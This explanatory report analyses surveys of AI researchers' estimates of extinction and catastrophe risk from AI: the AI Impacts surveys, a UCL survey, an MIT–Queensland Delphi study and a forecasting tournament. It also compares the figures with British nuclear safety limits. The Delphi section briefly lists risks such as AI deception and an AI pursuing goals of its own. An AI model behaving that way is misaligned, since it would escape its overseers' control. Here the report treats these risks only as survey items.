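The team sent different versions of the extinction question to different respondents, and about 95% of all respondents answered one of them. Only 655 people answered one particular version, which most respondents never received. This design has also misled some readers, who concluded that the rest had skipped the question.

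### The extinction questions

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the general question, they were told to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

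Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. Grace gives their wording in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey. Each asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in question 1 and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in question 2. Question 3 repeated question 1 and added "within the next 100 years".

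| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question, "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 1. AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2. Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 3. AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The answers to question 2 are too high to be consistent with those to question 1. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. No individual contradicted themselves, because each respondent saw only one version of the question. People often find an outcome more believable when given a specific account of how it would happen, which may have raised the answers to question 2.

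The medians make this effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so presumably few chose a figure between 5% and 10%. The share answering 10% or more was only four percentage points higher on question 2 than on question 1, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. It would be badly misleading to say that researchers had doubled their estimate.

It is also odd that the general question produced a lower mean than the others, because respondents had to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which should make disaster more likely, if anything. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably reminded people of the alternatives to disaster. Some may also have classed permanent disempowerment as merely bad on balance. The median was still 5%, so the format seems to have mattered most for people who would otherwise have given high answers.

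None of the questions covers extinction alone. A future in which people survive but machines permanently make all the important decisions would count as severe disempowerment. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and she cites some evidence, including respondents' written comments, that the share is small. The median estimate for extinction alone cannot be higher than the published one, so reports that researchers see "a 5% chance of extinction" overstate the result.

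### How widely the answers differed

Answers to question 1 differed widely, so the median of 5% does not mean that respondents roughly agreed on a small risk. Half gave 5% or less. The 47% who gave 10% or more must have averaged around 30% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. Grace and colleagues plotted a random sample of 800 answers to the general question, and these ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

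AI researchers are not close to a consensus on the size of this risk. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, and 62% gave it a chance of less than 10%. Both majorities are smaller than the 65% of AAAS members who favoured more nuclear plants.

Many of the optimists also saw a serious risk. On the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. By rough arithmetic, this group makes up about a third of all respondents and more than half of those who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

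This overlap makes it easy to quote the survey selectively. A writer could reassure the public by reporting only that 68% of AI researchers expect more good than harm, or alarm it by reporting only that most see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Both statements are true, and many researchers hold both views. The views are compatible, just as a doctor can expect a new drug to help a patient and still think it has a 5% chance of killing them.

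When asked how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify whose concerns or which risks, so this result does not contradict the extinction figures. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still think that most public discussion of it is confused.

### Changes between 2016 and 2023

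| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome halved, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. The share who supported giving more priority to safety research (research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI) rose from about half to more than two thirds.

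Respondents to the general question gave lower estimates of disaster in 2023 than in 2022. This is surprising, because ChatGPT had been released in between and the 2023 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner. The four added venues probably do not explain the fall, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the same views as the rest.

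Part of the explanation may be that more people finished the later survey. In 2022, 73% of participants reached the end, compared with 95% in 2023, and about a quarter of the 2022 participants did not answer the general question. If people who found talk of extinction silly were more likely to quit, the 2022 averages were too high. Grace's argument against this kind of bias relies on the 2023 completion rate, so it does not apply to the 2022 figures.

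The 5% median is also less stable than it looks in the table. In 2019 another team asked the same general question of 524 researchers who had published at the two original conferences, and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

### Thomas Dietterich and the wording of the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. The article criticised the survey for framing its questions in a way that promoted the idea of an existential threat. It also connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics of that focus say it distracts from present harms such as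 discrimination and loss of privacy.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risks from AI, funded the survey. Grace says that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please its funders. She adds that much of the money went to respondents, whom the team paid about $50 each to reduce bias in who took part. As with the industry-funded studies of GM food, the funding is a reason to check the methods, and AI Impacts has made that fairly easy by publishing its questions and anonymised data.

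On framing, Grace points out that four different questions about extinction-like outcomes produced median answers of 5% or 10%. The team also tested the questions on volunteers, who explained aloud how they understood them. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

This only partly answers the critics. They object to questions that mention extinction and ask for a number, and all four questions do both, so similar answers to the four cannot show that this did not distort the results. A fairer test would ask some researchers to name the most important effects of AI in their own words before suggesting any. Researchers' concerns do look different when the list is longer. Asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false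 information and 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, the two highest shares.

The criticism therefore has some force against using the survey to show that AI researchers worry most about extinction. It has less force against the probabilities they gave, because a researcher who thought extinction absurd could answer zero, even if the question had prompted them to consider it.

### The researchers who did not answer

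About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, so the results may have non-response bias. Grace argues that this response rate is normal for a large survey of specialists, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had a rate of only 4%.

One objection to the survey is that people who fear AI may have been more likely to take part. Grace's best reply is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5% to the direct extinction questions, the same as the whole group. For these respondents, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of extinction. Excluding everyone who had thought about it more would therefore leave the headline figure unchanged.

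Surveys of people drawn by the topic produce very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of question 1 before the event began, about three times the researchers' mean. The gap has several possible causes, because the audience members answered more than two years after the researchers, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and were not all AI researchers. Still, if the AI Impacts sample had consisted largely of people drawn by the topic, its median would probably have been well above 5%.

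The opposite bias is harder to rule out. Dietterich has clearly thought about AI risk and did not take part because of the questions, and looking at respondents who have thought little about the subject does not account for missing sceptics like him. Grace accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions. She mentions a tiny informal poll in which they made up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this is too high. Suppose the 10% figure is right and all of these people would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. If the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of all invited researchers giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would not change.

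A modest difference between respondents and non-respondents as a whole would matter more. If 48% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for everyone invited would drop to just under 5%. The finding that many researchers see a sizeable risk is much less sensitive to non-response. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more on the general question, about 22% of everyone invited would have done so.

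Grace also compared response rates across groups. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. These biases push in opposite directions, and neither is likely to be large.

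The result for respondents who had hardly thought about the subject shows that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. It also makes deferring to the survey harder to justify, because it shows that respondents could arrive at 5% without studying the question. The risk may be fairly obvious to anyone who works on AI, or 5% may simply be the number people choose when they think something is unlikely but do not want to dismiss it. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, which fits either explanation.

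### Unfamiliarity with small probabilities

Few people have much practice distinguishing a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance. A respondent who considers extinction from AI extremely unlikely might therefore write 5% and mean something far smaller.

Karger and colleagues (2023) asked American college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. They gave some of them examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those from people who received the question in the usual form.

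Grace doubts that this undermines the survey. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or much more, and it would be strange if they had all meant a tiny number. She also knows of only one study reporting the effect, and says that people who have thought longer about AI risk, and so have had more practice with the relevant probabilities, do not give lower answers.

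Her argument works well against the idea that respondents were rounding up, but less well against the possibility that many of them had no settled estimate and took their cue from the format. A box for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 100, while an example about lightning encourages odds of one in thousands or millions. Neither cue gives the respondent any information about AI. AI researchers use probabilities in their work, so they may be harder to sway than the average graduate. Giving the lightning version to a random part of the next sample would test this.

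### The researchers' forecasting record

Research on forecasting has often found that experts are poor at predicting events in their own field. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and their data on the timing of AI progress support the warning.

The team asked when machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they would be able to do all occupations. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations only by 2116. Answers also varied with the form of the question. Respondents who estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence by certain dates implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who named the years in which that chance would reach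 certain levels implied 17 years.

The researchers also seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, reports that respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by around 2050. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, emerged with the help of AI. This one early success cannot refute the forecast, which allowed some chance of a solution before 2050.

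This does not show whether their extinction estimates were too high or too low, and nobody can yet check those estimates. People who think safety research needs time will see faster progress as a reason for more worry, while others may reply that AI has become far more capable than the respondents expected without causing a catastrophe.

Grace largely accepts that the numbers are unreliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for closer study. She defends collecting them for two reasons. First, people often used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, but the survey shows that it is false. Second, she argues that governments have to guess how dangerous AI will be whether they regulate it or leave it alone, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than what officials assume.

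The first argument is very strong, because it depends only on many researchers having given substantial probabilities. The second gives less support to the specific figure of 5%. Informed people outside AI research have guessed very differently, and superforecasters, who have proven records on short-term questions, gave much lower numbers in a 2022 tournament. The survey also gives few of the reasons behind its numbers. In that respect it is more like the 1957 poll of reactor experts than Rasmussen's study, where critics could find and dispute the weak steps.

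### Policy answers and newer surveys

Respondents to the 2023 survey came closest to agreement on a policy question, with 70% saying that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the problem that an advanced AI may carry out a request to the letter and produce a result nobody intended. A small majority of respondents (54%) rated this problem as very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think that working on it was more valuable at present than working on other problems in AI.

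Respondents showed no such agreement about speed. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one. Evidently many people who saw at least a 5% chance of disaster did not want progress to slow down.

All of these answers are more than three years old. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and described its results in the *FAQ* as "coming soon", but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Researchers still use the 2023 data for comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 AI models' answers to question 1 with those of the 1,321 researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The models were probably trained on published polls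 like this one, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

There are signs that opinion has moved since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, because AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI progress in general, did not offer a halt, and asked what would make people optimistic, not what they would support. The samples may also differ. Because the new survey asked about policy, its result does not show that researchers' estimates of extinction risk have risen. Some may have come to favour a slowdown because they now think it is feasible.

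## Two surveys of AI experts with opposite headlines

Two studies published in 2026 seem to contradict each other about how worried AI experts are. Both results can be true, because the teams asked different people about different harms, and only the second team asked how likely the harm was. In March, a team at University College London (UCL) reported that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, as their biggest worry about AI. In June, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland reported that specialists in AI risk gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

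| | UCL | MIT and Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 272 specialists in AI risk |
| When | June and July 2024 | September to November 2025 |
| What they gave | The one thing that most worried them | Probabilities of five levels of harm from each risk |
| Harm in the headline | Existential risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm |

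### How the UCL team found its researchers

No list of all AI researchers exists, so O'Donovan and colleagues built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal accepts them. The list had about 165,000 people whose papers were posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey was started by 7,595 people and finished by 5,318, and the team kept 4,260 for analysis. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started. The people in the analysis make up 4.3% of those invited.

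This group is broader than the AI Impacts sample, which came from six leading venues. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI. Because 77% worked for universities or research organisations, the survey provides little evidence about opinion inside AI companies.

With so few replies, the sample could easily be unrepresentative, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection occurred. But the headline would probably still hold. Even if nonrespondents were twice as likely as respondents to name existential risk, the share among everyone invited would be below 7%.

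### What worried them most

The 3% comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into categories, and the team revised the categories and then coded all the answers by hand. Each answer could receive up to three codes, but the published shares add up to about 137%, so most answers probably received only one.

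| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk came 16th, but its rank depends on how the coders grouped the answers. They had separate categories for worries about keeping AI under human control, superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, which would rank first if the other categories stayed separate. The true total is lower if some answers had more than one of these codes. Combining categories also raises the total for concerns about how people use AI, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse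 or uncritical use. On any reasonable grouping, more researchers worried about how people use AI than about AI escaping control.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, answers "Our survey suggests not". She later concedes that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular case. Someone who wrote about bad actors may have meant spam or an engineered plague, and the coders would have put both under malicious use. The 3% therefore leaves out some people whose greatest worry may have been a catastrophe.

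About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed named hype more often (10% compared with 2%). Opinions may have shifted since, because the survey took place before companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

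### How researchers compared with the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents to tick possible harms on a list from a 2023 survey of the British public. Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% of researchers ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. After those three, researchers most often chose reduced social interaction, while the public chose worse customer service.

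Researchers and the public differed much more about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. The exact gaps mean little, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public. However, the UCL team found no substantial differences between the British researchers and the rest.

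AI researchers are more optimistic than the public overall, but they largely share its view of which harms to expect. On GM food, by contrast, most scientists see no special danger and much of the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. An expert's enthusiasm for AI is therefore poor evidence that they think it is safe.

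### Why a greatest worry is not a probability

In the UCL survey, 9% of those who answered the open question named misinformation as their greatest worry, yet 77% of researchers ticked it on the list. A risk can therefore worry many researchers even if few name it as their greatest worry. This may or may not be true of existential risk, which 3% named.

Suppose every researcher in the survey thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of causing widespread fraud. Many would sensibly name fraud because they expect it to happen. If they all did, no one would name existential risk, even though the median estimate of extinction risk would be 5%, the same as in most of the AI Impacts questions. Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still name it because nothing else would be as bad.

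O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask about probabilities because they think such questions treat researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that a single number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. This criticism is reasonable, given how inconsistent researchers' forecasts have been. But a survey without probabilities can't show that the risk is small, and Karanam accepts that the answers' value did not lie in their "predictive power".

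The UCL team goes further and recommends that policymakers and researchers work on harms already of clear public concern, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The 3% figure doesn't support that advice, because it shows only which problem each researcher would put first. A government has to divide its attention among many problems and may want to spend something on an unlikely one. The survey is better evidence that AI researchers don't think mainly about extinction.

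### How the Delphi study worked

The MIT and Queensland team used the Delphi method, a way of gathering expert judgement without a meeting. The experts answer separately and give reasons. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, the experts revise their answers if they wish, and the process repeats. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful person to sway the others. People who misunderstood a question can also correct themselves. But people may move towards the group because they dislike standing out, and the organisers can easily mistake this for learning.

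*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts in three monthly rounds starting in September 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database and from colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Only nine worked for a company developing the most advanced AI.

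These people probably know more about AI's dangers than the typical author of a machine-learning paper. They may also be more inclined to see danger, since people seldom spend years studying a risk they think is imaginary. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than their peers, and that each expert gave probabilities only for risks in their own specialty, where their concern may be highest. The number who claimed expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

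For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", meaning no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Both descriptions were short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigation |
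|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or an AI pursuing goals of its own. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The other 19 stayed above 5%.

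Combining these numbers into a total would be a mistake because the categories overlap heavily. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies is dangerous mostly because it makes other disasters more likely. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the risks together because they overlap.

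### How far the panel agreed

The headline percentages are averages of widely differing expert answers. For dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes how precisely the study measured the average, and individual answers varied much more. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, the standard deviation (a common measure of spread) was about 26 percentage points. In that case, some experts must have answered above 50%, and many probably answered close to zero.

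The median may be lower than the average, as in the AI Impacts surveys, so the median expert may have put fewer than 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that 10% is only a convenient reference point, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below it.

Saeri and colleagues don't compare the spread of these probabilities in the first and last rounds, so it is unclear whether seeing each other's answers brought the experts closer together. Either way, they were still far apart at the end. The paper says that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe and that the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. The experts' comments help explain why. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, some thought harm could become catastrophic quickly and others thought present designs had no goals of their own, a disagreement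 that seeing the group's averages again is unlikely to settle.

The panel agreed more about who should act. Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of responsibility as a consensus if at least 90% were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were on the median itself. For most risks, the experts reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible. They generally rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible too. As at Asilomar in 1975, people with very different views of the danger agreed about part of the response.

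All 272 experts also picked the three risks that most concerned them, which allows a rough comparison with the UCL survey. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, but only 21.6% of experts picked it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and 20th in severity. Even among risk specialists, top concerns are a poor guide to which risks they think are most likely to cause a catastrophe.

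### What counted as a catastrophe

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if it causes any one of several harms, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, the collapse of democracy worldwide or a global loss of privacy. Because the experts rated these harms together, the study gives no separate probability for mass death, though a reader of the headlines could easily think it does.

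These harms are far from equal. The American radiation proposal implies a value of about $10 million per death avoided. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold, and even a much lower value would leave a large gap. Saeri and colleagues admit a similar problem with political harms, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

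Losses of $100 billion can also build up without anything most people would call a catastrophe. The world economy produces more than a thousand times that amount each year. One expert, rating the risk of discrimination, wrote that even with mitigation it would be hard to keep losses from biased AI below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another expert might have ignored the dollar figure and gone by the words "economic collapse" beside it. Both would have been using the scale as written, but estimating the probability of very different events.

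The Delphi results differ less from UCL's once the definition is clear. Several harms, such as malicious use and false information, ranked near the top in both. The two groups may still disagree about how dangerous these harms are, since the UCL team didn't ask how much damage they would do. But neither study supports the idea that ordinary researchers worry about everyday misuse while risk specialists worry only about machines taking over.

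The broad definition also helps explain why other forecasts are much lower. Saeri and colleagues mention tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but those forecasters were estimating the chance of some 800 million deaths, so their numbers don't contradict the panel's.

### Would such a risk be intolerable in nuclear power?

In MIT Sloan's announcement, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech and an author of the study, said that established industries, including aviation and nuclear power, would consider risks this high "intolerable". The paper makes a similar claim about risk-governance frameworks in general, but the two guidelines it cites concern American dams, so the claim is worth checking against reactor limits.

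Those limits are yearly, so the first step is to convert the 10%. If the chance is the same each year, avoiding a catastrophe for five years has a probability of 90%, and the yearly chance is

1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, one in 48. The real chance would probably rise over the period as AI becomes more capable, but an average is enough here.

Britain has published unusually explicit limits on nuclear risk. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) explains them for the general public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over reactor regulation from HSE, and its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) adds a limit for accidents that kill many people.

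| Event | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Death of any one member of the public because of a large industrial plant: the most that HSE would tolerate | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same for a new nuclear power station: HSE's benchmark | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accident at a nuclear site that eventually kills 100 or more people: ONR's upper level | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI catastrophe, if the chance over five years is 10% | 1 in 48 |

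At first sight Thompson is right, since 2.1% is about 2,000 times the limit for an accident that kills 100 people. If an AI catastrophe means a million deaths, it would be 10,000 times as deadly as that accident.

The limits on risk to one person give a very different answer. A million deaths would kill about one person in 8,200 worldwide. At a one in 48 chance each year, the average person's risk of dying this way would be about one in 400,000 a year, well within HSE's limit of one in 10,000 and even its stricter benchmark. An AI catastrophe with the same yearly chance would have to kill about 40 million people to reach that limit. Regulators set separate limits for large accidents because a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die at once. The limit for large accidents is therefore the better comparison, though it has its own problems.

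One is that it applies to a single site, while the AI estimate covers a whole technology worldwide. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors had a one in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the annual chance of one somewhere would be about 0.4%. The AI figure would then be about five times as high, rather than 2,000 times. But a million deaths would be far worse than 100, so the comparison still supports Thompson if the catastrophe is lethal.

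Thompson's claim about nuclear power fails if the catastrophe is financial. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion, and Belarus has put its own losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over 30 years. Both accidents were catastrophes under the Delphi study's definition. Two such accidents in the roughly 70 years since reactors began supplying electricity is a rate of about 3% a year, or a 13% chance in any five years. That is similar to the level of risk that Thompson said nuclear power would never be allowed.

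Two accidents are too few for a precise rate, and today's reactors are probably safer than the average over those 70 years. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after Fukushima, and Germany decided to abandon nuclear power. Still, most countries with reactors kept running them, which suggests that they treat a risk of very large financial losses less strictly than a risk of mass death.

### Expert judgement and safety cases

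The AI and reactor figures also come from different methods. Engineers model a reactor accident step by step, but the Delphi panel had no such model. Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's averages as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

The reactor figures contain judgement too. In 1988, HSE had an engineering estimate of about one in a million a year for an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. It allowed for human error and other factors it couldn't calculate by saying the true chance was below one in 100,000. In the revised document, it concluded that these factors would raise the probability of a large release less than tenfold in a well-designed system. Older reactor calculations have proved too optimistic, and this one might be as well. But an outsider can examine the calculation and dispute a particular step, while the Delphi averages come with only the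 experts' brief comments.

Because of this difference, AI has not been shown to exceed a nuclear safety limit. But Thompson's point can be made more strongly, without relying on the 10% being accurate. AI developers generally don't need a licence, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant in Britain does, and has to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, tells inspectors to expect cautious assumptions where the operator is uncertain. An operator would not get a licence if its best evidence was a panel of specialists whose answers ranged from near zero to above 50%.

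Whether they should is a policy question, and HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerable risk "are not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who have to bear the risk. It defined tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, provided that someone is controlling it properly. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel what benefits AI would bring, so a reader who accepts all the panel's probabilities still has to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

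## Attempts to find out why experts disagree about AI extinction

Surveys show that experts give very different probabilities of extinction from AI, but seldom show why. People with low estimates may not have heard the best arguments for worrying, or worried people may talk too much to each other. The two sides may also expect AI to improve at different speeds. Since 2022 researchers have tested these explanations by paying people to argue, measuring what they know and interviewing them at length. Learning each other's arguments has barely brought the two sides closer. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how far to trust a long argument about something that has never happened. The median estimate also depends heavily on whom the organisers invite.

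### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. The other experts worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run threats in general. Participants made their own forecasts, compared them with those of a team and wrote down their arguments.

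Forecasting tournaments normally reward accurate predictions, but this doesn't work for extinction, because nobody could be paid after it happened and those who predicted survival would have to wait until 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher the closer they came. Participants could also earn bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others believe, so it favours accurate forecasts about AI only if those beliefs are accurate.

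The Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. It reported the nuclear forecasts, while Hadshar reported the AI forecasts and Williams reported the pathogen forecasts.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist in that risk | Number of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 29 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 13 |
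| Natural and engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 7 |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey without discussion, because the organisers feared that written arguments about engineered diseases could spread dangerous information. Williams warns that the specialists who answered are not representative of their field.

Specialists and superforecasters differed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was not unusual. The AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters', compared with about seven times for the nuclear specialists and more than 80 times for the pathogen specialists. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for the other risks, so some of the disagreement is probably about how likely disasters are in general rather than about AI.

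Recruitment may have contributed to this. The institute looked for experts partly in organisations that work on threats to humanity, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The medians also hide how much individuals differed, which *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examines. Seven of 163 participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, one in 20 put it below about one in a million, and another one in 20 put it above 37%.

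### Why months of argument changed so little

In July 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view, especially when no result will embarrass them soon. The researchers point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

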